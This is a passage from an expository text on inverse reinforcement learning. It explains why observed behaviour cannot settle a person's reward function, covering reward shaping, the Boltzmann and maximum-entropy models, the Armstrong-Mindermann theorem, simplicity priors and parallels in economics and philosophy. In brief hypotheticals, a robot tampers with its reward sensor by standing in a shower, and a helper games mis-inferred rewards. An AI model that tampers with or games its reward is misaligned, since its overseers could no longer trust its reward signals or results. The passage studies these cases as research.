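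A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, since it makes every policy equally good. Watching the walker in more places doesn't rule it out, because zero reward fits any behaviour there too. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no program can always recognise indifference. An agent that wants nothing may act just like one that wants something, so a program that always identified the indifferent agent would sometimes be wrong about the other. They therefore require a program to find the right answer only when the agent wants something.

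To choose among the remaining reward functions, Ng and Russell preferred those that make the observed action better than the next best by a wide margin, and they added a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. This rule gives a definite answer, but the walker's behaviour provides no evidence that the walker's goals have either feature.

### Three models of behaviour

IRL programs mostly use one of three planners. One is the optimal model, in which the agent takes only actions with the highest Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

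The second is the Boltzmann-rational model that MacDermott and colleagues use to score goals, applied here to Q-values:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the sum covers every action a′ available in s. The number β says how reliably the agent picks the best action. At the corner, a doughnut is worth 6 to the walker and lunch at the café is worth 7.29 after discounting. If β is 1, the walker goes on to the café with probability 0.78. If β is 0.1, the probability is only 0.53.

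The third model, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for keeping one's choices varied. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t (R + α H),

where R is the reward at step t and H is the entropy of the agent's choice at that step. Entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it tosses a coin between two actions. The resulting choice probabilities have the same form as in the Boltzmann model, with 1/α in place of β, but the Q-values now allow for the agent's own randomness later on.

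Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents can have opposite preferences under the same reward. Suppose one street has a single restaurant worth 5, and another has ten restaurants worth 4 each. The discount factor is 0.9, and α and β are both 1. A Boltzmann-rational agent compares 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 with 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and takes the first street with probability 0.71. A maximum-entropy agent values the second street at 0.9 × (4 + ln 10) = 5.67 and takes it with probability 0.76. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest why people might behave a little like the maximum-entropy agent. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections that are easy to miss.

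### Changes to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal

Skalse and Abate describe the rewards that fit a policy by listing the changes to a reward function that don't affect what the agent does.

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This never changes which policy is best.

**Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all the potentials are equal.

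**Redistribution over next states** applies when an action can have more than one result. It raises the reward for some results and lowers it for others while keeping the action's expected reward the same. It can also assign any reward to results that never happen.

As an example of shaping, suppose a person can spend each hour at home or in a café. Staying in the café for an hour is worth 0.5, and nothing else is worth anything. The discount factor is 0.9. We give home a potential of 0 and the café a potential of 10.

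| Transition | Original reward | Amount added | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Home to café | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Café to home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| Café to café | 0.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −0.5 |

Both reward functions lead to the same behaviour, even though the shaped rewards seem to describe a different person, who loves arriving at the café, dislikes being there and hates leaving. For someone at home, going to the café and staying there is worth 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5 under the original rewards and 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 under the shaped rewards. Staying at home is worth 0 under both.

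This works for any potentials because the additions cancel. On a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which we discount by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. After n moves, only γ^nΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The return of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and so does every action's Q-value in that state, so optimal actions stay optimal. The shift multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same too. Skalse and Abate prove that the maximum-entropy policy also stays the same.

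They then show exactly how much each model leaves open.

| Model | Rewards that fit the same policy | What those rewards agree about in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | any that keep the same actions optimal in every state | which policies are best |
| Boltzmann-rational | those that differ by shaping and redistribution | how all policies rank |
| Maximum causal entropy | those that differ by shaping and redistribution | how all policies rank |

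We learn more from an agent whose choices are partly random than from one that always picks the best option, because the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option is than another. If the walker picks the café 78 per cent of the time and β is 1, the café must be better by ln(0.78/0.22), or about 1.3. If the walker always picks it, we learn only that it is better. The doughnut could be worth almost as much as the lunch, or it could be worth −1,000, so a helper who found the café closed would not know whether to suggest the doughnut shop. The optimal model gives a full ranking of policies only in special cases, such as a world with one state and two actions.

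Knowing β fixes the scale of the rewards. A reward gap of 1.3 with β at 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 13 with β at 0.1.

### What changes when the helper is more capable

Shaping and redistribution are also harmless if the helper faces the same environment as the person and uses the same discount factor. But a helper more capable than the person may be able to do things the person can't, and it may plan further ahead.

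Suppose the bus to the café comes half the time, and a person who sets off without catching it ends up back at home. Setting off has a reward of 0 either way. If we instead give −20 when the person arrives and +20 when the bus doesn't come, the average is still 0, so the person's behaviour fits both reward functions equally well.

Now a helper can order a taxi, so anyone who sets off will arrive. Under the original rewards, the trip is worth 4.5, so the helper should send the person. Under the redistributed rewards, it is worth −20 + 4.5 = −15.5, so the helper keeps the person at home. If the helper could stop the buses, it would do even worse by sending the person out every hour to wait for a bus that never came, and it would count each failed trip as a gain of 20.

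Shaping can mislead a helper that uses a different discount factor, perhaps because it treats the person's impatience as a mistake. Suppose trips to the café are reliable again and the helper plans with a discount factor of 0.99. Going to the café and staying there is worth 0.99 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 49.5 under the original rewards. Under the shaped rewards it is worth 9 − 49.5 = −40.5, while staying at home is still worth 0. The potentials no longer cancel, so each hour in the café adds a penalty of (0.99 − 0.9) × 10 = 0.9, which is larger than the person's original reward of 0.5.

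Skalse and Abate prove general versions of both results. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for two that rank all policies alike, to 1, for a reward function and its exact opposite. If the helper's environment or discount factor differs from the person's at all, the rewards that fit the person's policy include some that are at distance 1 from each other in the helper's setting. (For discount factors, this requires only that the agent's actions make some difference to what happens next.)

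These are worst-case results, and in the café example the worst case has to be extreme. With a potential of 10, the helper makes the wrong choice only if its discount factor is above about 0.947. To reverse the choice at 0.905, we need a potential of 100, which makes arriving at the café worth 90 and leaving it worth −100. An interpreter could reasonably doubt that anyone feels this way about a café. But the policy doesn't support that doubt, which comes from knowing what people are like, as does Lewis's objection to a basic craving for mud.

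### Learning from more than one situation

Changing the situation can also help, if we can watch how the person responds. Amin and Singh imagine an agent that always takes the shortest path to a certain square, x, in a maze. Perhaps only x matters to it, or perhaps it also values another square, y, and passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. We can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y matters to it, and we also learn something about how much.

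Amin and Singh work out how quickly we could learn an optimal agent's rewards if we could redesign its world completely. Their method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state is at least as rewarding. Keep the preferred states and repeat until only the best is left, then find the worst state in the same way.
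2. In each remaining state, let the agent either stay or take a gamble between the worst state and the best. Adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, an agent that is indifferent to a gamble with a 0.3 chance of the worst state must value its current state at 0.7.

One environment can test many states at once, and each new environment halves the remaining uncertainty. For 1,000 states and a maximum error of 0.01, fewer than 30 environments are enough. The second stage is close to Ramsey's method of measuring values with bets. It avoids the difficulty Davidson saw in using bets with a stranger, because IRL assumes the agent already understands the odds.

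Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange a person's world like this. They also studied a more limited experimenter, who could only put up walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even with the best single maze, the estimated reward for at least one square was typically off by more than 5. They therefore propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

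For maximum-entropy agents, two situations can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, begin by showing how much one policy leaves open. We can choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The café example has two states with two actions each, so there are four rewards to find. The policy gives only two independent numbers, the probability of setting off from home and the probability of leaving the café. That leaves two numbers free, one for each state.

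Cao and colleagues then suppose we observe two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or different environments. If the two situations differ enough in their effects, only one reward function fits both agents, apart from an added constant. A second discount factor is enough in the café example. Someone with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.99 would tend to go to the café under the original rewards and stay at home under the shaped ones, so we could tell which rewards were right.

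A deadline can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied agents who have a limited number of steps and whose rewards don't change over time. If the person in our example is at home with one hour left, they have no future to consider. They would be indifferent between staying and setting off under the original rewards, but under the shaped rewards setting off would bring an immediate 9, and with α at 1 they would almost always go. Cao and colleagues extend this result to environments that involve chance. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) continues the work on learning from several agents.

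All these methods need the person's goals to stay the same while the situation changes. The walker may want a different lunch on holiday than on a working day. We would sometimes notice this because no single reward function would fit both sets of behaviour, but one could also fit by accident. Cao and colleagues add that if the two situations are very similar, small errors in measuring the policies can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

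They also assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, which rules out redistribution. This would be reasonable for someone who didn't care whether the bus came, but wrong for someone who hates waiting in vain. We would discover the mistake only when something changed how often the bus came.

Tasks need to vary even when the person helps the machine learn. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) note in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity remains if the two work together on only one task, even if the person actively tries to show what they want.

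### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied nearly the same question since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. They too assume that people think ahead and choose well, but they attribute apparent randomness to a small extra payoff on each option, which changes from moment to moment and which the person knows but the observer doesn't. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if these payoffs follow a certain bell-like distribution, the person's choices have the same probabilities as those of a maximum-entropy agent, so an observer could not distinguish the two models using only a record of situations and actions.

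A helper may still need to know which account is true. Suppose the walker chooses the café on 78 days out of 100 and the doughnut shop on the other 22. On the economists' account, the walker had a good reason to want a doughnut on each of those 22 days, and the helper should not interfere. If the randomness is error, the helper should suggest the café every day. The reward function for the two meals is the same in both cases, so even a perfect method of finding it would not show which account is true.

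Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices in these models determine rewards only up to potential shaping. The usual remedy in economics is to pick one action in each state and assume that we know its reward. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. According to Kang, the method has three steps:

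1. Compare how often the person chooses each action with how often they choose the one whose reward we know. This gives the differences between Q-values.
2. Use the known reward to work out the value of each state.
3. Subtract the expected future value from each Q-value, which leaves the immediate reward.

In the café example, we could assume that going home or staying home always has a reward of 0. This rules out the shaped rewards, since they give −10 for going home from the café.

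Kang calls this a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true as long as we use the rewards in the original environment with the original discount factor. But if someone really hates leaving the café, setting the reward for leaving to 0 would give a more patient helper the wrong goal.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the potentials from data instead. In adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's moves from those of a program trained to imitate the expert. The classifier's score has one part for the reward and another for the potential. Kang argues that even if training succeeds perfectly and actions have predictable results, we can learn from the score only how likely the expert is to take each action, which we could have learned from the policy itself. Separating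 the reward from the potential requires further conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state.

Economists accept these difficulties because they often want to predict what people will do under conditions that have never existed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Since the tax had hardly changed, past data could not show directly what would happen if it fell. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred Danish drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars, then simulated lower car taxes combined with higher petrol taxes. They predicted that this would make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on the inferred preferences remaining accurate under the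 new taxes, so they rely on the kind of assumptions that Magnac and Thesmar showed to be necessary.

### Choosing routes on Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world use of IRL. The reward function had 360 million parameters, and the recommendations based on it improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent.

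Route choice avoids most of the problems above. The program recommends routes on the same roads that the travellers used, and a right turn has the same effect whether the driver or the program chose it, so shaping and redistribution do little harm. Travellers also say where they want to go, so the program only has to infer how they would like to get there. It could not tell from the trips whether the walker who entered the doughnut shop's address would have been happier at the café.

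## Why a policy cannot be split into goals and mistakes without further assumptions

In the café examples, we knew how the person turned goals into choices. Without that knowledge, we have to infer both the planner and the reward function from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the behaviour then cannot rule out any reward function. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, does not solve the problem.

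### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume, as Christiano does, that the observer already knows the person's complete policy π. The observer then only has to decompose π into a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π.

Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. For example, everything the walker does is consistent with having the sole goal of getting soaked in the rain, if the walker's planner leads into the doughnut shop regardless of the goal. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π will produce it for at least one reward function.

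New observations don't help if we don't know the planner. Whatever the walker does on a new street becomes part of π, and the same proof applies to the extended π. If we know that an agent is rational, however, we can learn what it values by moving the walls of its maze.

We can also state the problem in terms of probability. To judge how strongly some behaviour supports a goal, we need to know how likely the behaviour would be if the person had that goal:

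P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum covers every planner. P(p) is the probability we give each planner before seeing any behaviour. Without it, we can't calculate whether buying a doughnut is evidence that the walker likes doughnuts or evidence that the walker hates them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be the case unless we add a further premise.

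### Half of the worst possible loss

A cautious helper might accept that it doesn't know the goal and look for a policy that works tolerably well for any goal. We can measure its success by its regret, Reg(π, R), which is the reward that the best policy would earn under R minus the reward that the helper's policy π earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*:

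max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever policy the helper adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose a helper brings the walker a café lunch with probability q and a doughnut otherwise. If lunch is worth 1 and a doughnut 0, the helper's expected regret is 1 − q. If the values are reversed, it is q. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, and the helper can't guarantee a regret below half the maximum of 1. Tossing a coin achieves exactly half. Doing nothing doesn't avoid this bound, because it is also a policy.

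Everitt and colleagues studied robots with unreliable reward signals. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If the robot stays in the shower, it may be relying on a false reading, but if it bakes cakes instead, the reading for cakes might be the false one. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly treat human behaviour as a signal of the person's goal that the planner distorts. A reviewer of their conference submission thought this step took little work and advised them to emphasize their argument about simplicity more.

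*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result about what share of the attainable value a policy loses. In one example there are two states, and only one has value under the true reward function, but we don't know which. The best policy alternates between them and loses half of the attainable value, whichever state has value.

These bounds are for the worst case over a very wide range of goals, many of them absurd, so they don't imply that a real helper would do this badly. But a better guarantee requires an assumption that rules out some of those goals.

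### Four rival readings of the walker

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" decompositions that we can build from any policy.

- The indifferent planner follows π whatever the reward function is, so we can pair it with a reward of zero for everything.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. We pair it with a reward function R_π that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
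- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. We pair it with −R_π, which gives −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

We can also start from any sensible decomposition (p, R) and reverse both parts. The reversed planner −p changes the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so −p(−R) = p(R). In the temptation reading of the walker, café lunch has a reward of 10, a doughnut 6 and no lunch 0, and the planner doubles the value of anything within reach. The doughnut counts for 12, so the walker goes in for it. In the reversed reading, the café has a reward of −10 and the doughnut −6, but the planner changes these back to 10 and 6 and then doubles the doughnut to 12, so the walker still goes in for the doughnut.

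| Decomposition | Why the walker turns in | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | the walker always does this, and nothing matters to them | anything, since every outcome is equally good |
| Greedy planner, R_π | turning in earns 1 and walking on earns 0 | make sure the walker goes on doing exactly the same things |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | turning in earns −1, and the walker picks the worst action | make the walker do something different at every step |
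| Temptation, both parts reversed | the walker wants to go hungry but is bad at it | keep the walker away from all food |

All four readings predict the walker's behaviour perfectly. The walker never makes a mistake under the first two, while everything they do is a mistake under the third. If the helper acted on the third reading, it would send the walker on to the café, as it would under the temptation reading, but it would also stop them from looking before they cross the road.

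Less contrived readings can also conflict. Armstrong describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, and then switches to pressing another. Perhaps the machine wants to press the first button and X overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery. It may have wanted to press the second all along, and X frees it from an obligation. Or X may change which button gives it pleasure. We know exactly what the machine will do, but whether pressing X would be a kindness depends on which account we accept.

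### Reversing a noisy choice

Suppose the walker chooses the café on 73 per cent of days and the doughnut shop on the rest. If the walker is Boltzmann-rational, the probability of choosing the café is

P(café) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × D)),

where D is the value of the café minus the value of the doughnut. Solving for the product gives β × D = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The café could be better by 1 with β at 1, but it could also be worse by 1 with β at −1, which describes a walker who tends to choose the worse option. More days of observation would measure the 73 per cent more precisely, but would tell us nothing more about the two factors separately.

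If β is the same for every choice, not knowing its size does no harm, because it only changes the units. But people may be more careful about some choices than others. Suppose the walker also chooses the bus over walking 73 per cent of the time. If β is 1 for lunch and 0.1 for travel, the bus matters ten times as much as the café. If β is the same for both, they matter equally. A helper that could provide only one of them would need to know which case is true.

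Not knowing the sign of β is worse, because getting it wrong reverses the advice. Researchers usually rule out negative values in advance. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) defines β as zero or more. This is a very reasonable assumption, but no record of choices could justify it. Adding a sign to the goal-directedness score, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, would show only that the walker gets café lunches more often than chance. To conclude that the walker wants them, we have to assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

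### Why simplicity does not help

A natural objection to the reversed walker is that it is needlessly complicated. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Kosoy's rule does. A typical simplicity prior gives each decomposition a probability proportional to 2^(−K).

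The argument about the degenerate decompositions has three steps:

1. A program for any decomposition (p, R) becomes a program for π if we add an instruction to apply p to R. So no decomposition can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. A program for π becomes a program for a degenerate decomposition if we add a few lines. The indifferent planner needs "ignore the reward". The greedy one needs a test of whether an action matches π and a search for the highest score.
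3. The degenerate decompositions are therefore only slightly longer than the shortest decomposition possible.

How many bits "slightly" means depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann consider three conversions that turn any decomposition into one of the degenerate ones, and a fourth that reverses both of its parts. They call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits. In such a language, each degenerate decomposition is within c bits of the shortest one that fits π. Any sensible decomposition is also within c bits of its reverse, since reversing it twice gives back the original.

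Counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add a penalty for time, one using the running time and the other its logarithm. The indifferent planner is unaffected, because it runs π only once. The greedy planner may run π many times, because it has to check every action against π to find the best one. But it and the third planner can avoid the penalty if planners may read the program that computes the reward. A planner that recognises the form "1 for doing what π does" can skip the search and run π directly.

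Limiting the complexity of only one part doesn't help either. A reward of zero is as simple as a reward function can be, and the greedy planner is a very simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate decompositions, but still allows one that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the other half. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He takes it as a sign, but not a proof, that the other complexity penalties used in machine learning would also fail.

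### What is proved and what is argued

These proofs don't show that a simplicity prior would choose a degenerate decomposition. If the sensible decomposition were the shortest, and the indifferent one were 100 bits longer, the prior would favour the sensible one by 2^100 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that the sensible decomposition is considerably longer than the shortest one. They conjecture this and give three arguments for it.

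The first argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible planner has to include this "anchoring" effect, its exact size for each person and product, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that deciding what counts as a mistake requires many choices that the policy does not settle. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate standard decision theory. Their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition that we would endorse therefore contains information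 about the people judging it. Finally, people have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

The first argument is weak on its own because human behaviour is complicated too. Every decomposition that fits it will be long, so the argument must also show that the sensible one is longer than the others. The proofs do not rule out the possibility that people behave as they do because they have certain goals and biases, and that the shortest program for π works by computing them. The indifferent planner would then have to contain the sensible decomposition plus a few extra lines.

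The second argument is stronger. A sensible decomposition lets us calculate both what the walker will do and how far each choice falls short of the best one, so it must be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and this list of mistakes. If the list is hard to compute from the policy, the sensible decomposition must be longer than the indifferent one, which needs only the policy. Whether it is hard to compute is disputed, but the long failure to find a method is some evidence that it is. It is also quite possible that nothing in the brain corresponds to one planner and one reward function, in which case the shortest account of behaviour would mention neither.

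One conference reviewer had similar doubts about the first draft. The draft assumed, with little defence, that the sensible decomposition is complex even given the policy, and it set no upper bound on the constant c. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation in reply convincing. Another reviewer complained that a paper about human irrationality contained no human data.

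### The choice of language

We could invent a programming language in which the symbol "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes millions of symbols. The simplest decomposition would then be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be intuitively small, but they acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

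In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Any two general-purpose languages agree about the length of every program to within a fixed number of bits, and the penalty for repeated wrong predictions eventually exceeds that number. But every decomposition of π predicts perfectly, so further observation never changes their relative odds. If the temptation reading is 5 bits shorter than its reverse, the odds stay at 32 to 1 in its favour. In a language where it is 5 bits longer, they stay at 32 to 1 against it.

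In many languages the reversed reading probably needs a few extra symbols for the minus signs, which weakens the claim that simplicity cannot tell a goal from its opposite. Someone who trusts Occam's razor could accept odds of 32 to 1 against the reversed reading. But those odds would depend on the language we happened to use to describe planners. If we chose a language because it made sensible human goals short to write, we would have put our assumptions about people into the language, and we could not have learned them by observing π.

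### Angels and gravity

The same construction works in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a joke theory called *Angel General Relativity*, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could favour general relativity over the angels, but this doesn't matter to engineers, because both theories predict the same orbit for a satellite.

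Two theories of a person's preferences can make the same predictions but lead someone trying to help to act very differently. Readers of the essay discussed someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. On one theory, this person would rather drink less coffee, and drinking it is a mistake. On another, the person is mistaken to avoid heroin, since anyone who tried it would then behave as if they wanted more. Both theories can predict everything the person does, but a helper who accepted the first would make it easier to wake up without coffee, while one who accepted the second would supply heroin.

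The difference is what we want the theory for. Someone who cared about the welfare of angels would have a practical reason to know whether they exist, and would be as stuck as the helper.

Physicists also divide what happens into laws and starting conditions, and they too could choose a degenerate division, such as a single law that lists every event in history. They couldn't use that law to work out what would have happened if the Moon had been half as heavy. Physicists can set up new conditions and see whether their laws still hold. But the walker's policy already includes what the walker would do under every condition, so no further experiment on behaviour could show which division is right.

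### Kasparov's win

Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL to machine learning with Andrew Ng, was not worried by this. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *Human Compatible*, he considers the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game, but that his decision-making was so completely reversed that he kept playing the best moves he could find. His smiles after winning would then be failed attempts to look unhappy.

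Russell thinks this makes the word "preference" meaningless. He imagines a chess player who resigns whenever there is an obvious win, such as checkmate in one move. It would be wrong to say that this player wants to win. Likewise, if people choose a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, it would be absurd to say that they prefer the coal but are too stupid to choose it. Russell proposes assuming "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. We can then infer preferences from easy choices and use them to interpret hard ones. For example, Lee Sedol lost at Go to the program AlphaGo because he couldn't calculate the winning moves, not because he wanted to lose.

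Minimal rationality is a good reason to reject the reversed readings, because the anti-greedy walker picks the worse action even when the better one is obvious, and the walker who wants to go hungry could just not eat. But it doesn't exclude the other two degenerate readings, because the greedy walker always makes the obvious choice, and for the indifferent walker no choice is better than any other. It also doesn't settle whether the walker gave in to temptation. Buying a doughnut takes no calculation, so under the rule it would normally count as a preference, yet Russell himself lists weakness of will among the ways people depart from rationality.

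Armstrong replies in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*. He reports that Russell pointed to a game that Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and he agrees that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose. But Armstrong has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter without making it obvious, and sometimes he won anyway because she missed the trick he had left for her. A bad move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake is a mistake, but the same move against a child with 700,000 Monopoly dollars at stake may be deliberate. We can tell these cases apart because we know what money and children mean to people, but an observer who had only the moves could not.

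Armstrong calls this kind of knowledge a normative assumption, and suggests that language models could supply it because they were trained on so much human writing. He told GPT-3, an early language model, that Kasparov had made a slightly inferior queen move. The model answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win when his opponent was Deep Blue, but probably cared more about encouraging his daughter when he was playing her. A reader who repeated the test got similar answers from a version trained with human feedback, but many different unhelpful ones from the original version. This suggests that some of the assumptions came from the people who gave the feedback.

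The two men disagree less than it first appears. Russell said the difference might be one of emphasis, and minimal rationality is a normative assumption too. Everitt and colleagues also avoid their own theorem's conclusion by adding assumptions. For all their positive results, they assume that designers have ensured the reward signal is accurate in certain situations, such as when the robot is back in the lab, and that only a limited number of other situations can mislead the robot.

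### How many assumptions are enough

Armstrong argued that a few obvious assumptions are not enough to identify the right reward function. If they were, the theorem would have little practical importance. In a discussion of his informal version of the theorem, one reader said he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and thought this example was enough to reject the reversed reward function and others like it. Armstrong agreed that we can easily reject any particular reward function, but replied that a huge number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He said that by the time we had excluded them all, we would have written the right one by hand.

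How much we can learn about a person's goals depends on how much rationality we assume. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If we assume only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, we can do almost as well as they do by copying their last choice, but no method can reliably estimate how much better one option is than another. If we assume instead that the person's choices become Boltzmann-rational, with a β that we know, we can learn these differences too.

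We could also avoid assuming a model of how people plan by collecting examples of behaviour whose goals we already know. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and train a program on such examples to infer rewards directly from behaviour. With enough data, its guesses become as good as the behaviour allows, provided people behave the same way in training and in use. In simulated robot tasks, it could infer the goal even from very poor demonstrations.

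The normative assumption is now in the labels. If we ask someone to steer a robot arm to a red block, we can fairly safely assume that reaching the block is their goal. But we can't give the walker a taste in lunch by asking, and a program trained on people following instructions may not recognise temptation.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which a program learns human preferences from a small number of labels and a large amount of text. We tell the program that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and a few similar things. This gives it a rough idea of what a preference is, which it can use to interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias and learn the rest from them. Without those first labels, the extra text is only more behaviour. The program could predict that a psychologist would write a certain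 paper, but it would have no reason to believe the paper's claims about bias, just as we don't take a dishonest politician's speech at face value.

In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate. Armstrong thinks that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and more like a preference than like hindsight bias or racial bias. A program might therefore sort our examples correctly and still misclassify the first case we hadn't labelled. Copying the part of the brain that usually lets people judge what others want may be no easier, because that part may be just as entangled with everything else. We would then need to understand how people interpret each other before we could find it.

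## Interpretive principles tested against rival readings of one policy

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett proposed normative assumptions decades before Armstrong and Mindermann gave them that name. Davidson's interpreter has to separate belief from meaning, just as an IRL program has to separate the planner from the reward function, and each must fix one of the two by assumption to work out the other. We can therefore match the assumptions across the two fields, then ask how well the philosophers' versions handle the rival readings of the walker.

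### Matching the two vocabularies

| Philosophy | Nearest counterpart in IRL | For the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | an assumption about the planner, such as that it is optimal or Boltzmann-rational | people mostly do what serves their goals |
| Humanity | a model of ordinary human error | food within reach tempts people |
| Eligibility | a prior over reward functions, meaning the probability of each one before any observation | people want lunch, not a particular series of steps |
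| Indeterminacy | an equivalence class, meaning all the reward functions that fit the same policy | no fact settles which member of the class is right |

In Lewis's early statement of charity, we assume that Karl learns roughly as we do and shares our basic values. A programmer could write down a similar IRL model, in which people share most of one planner and one reward function and behave differently mainly because they have had different experiences.

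Armstrong and Mindermann come close to the principle of humanity without using the name. They call a decomposition reasonable if it is "compatible with human judgements about rationality". People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

Eligibility differs slightly from a prior. According to Elliott, Lewis's limits on content are presumptions that can give way, and they mainly serve to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. A prior enters the calculation from the start, so a strong one can outweigh a somewhat better fit. The difference doesn't matter for the walker, because all the rival readings fit perfectly.

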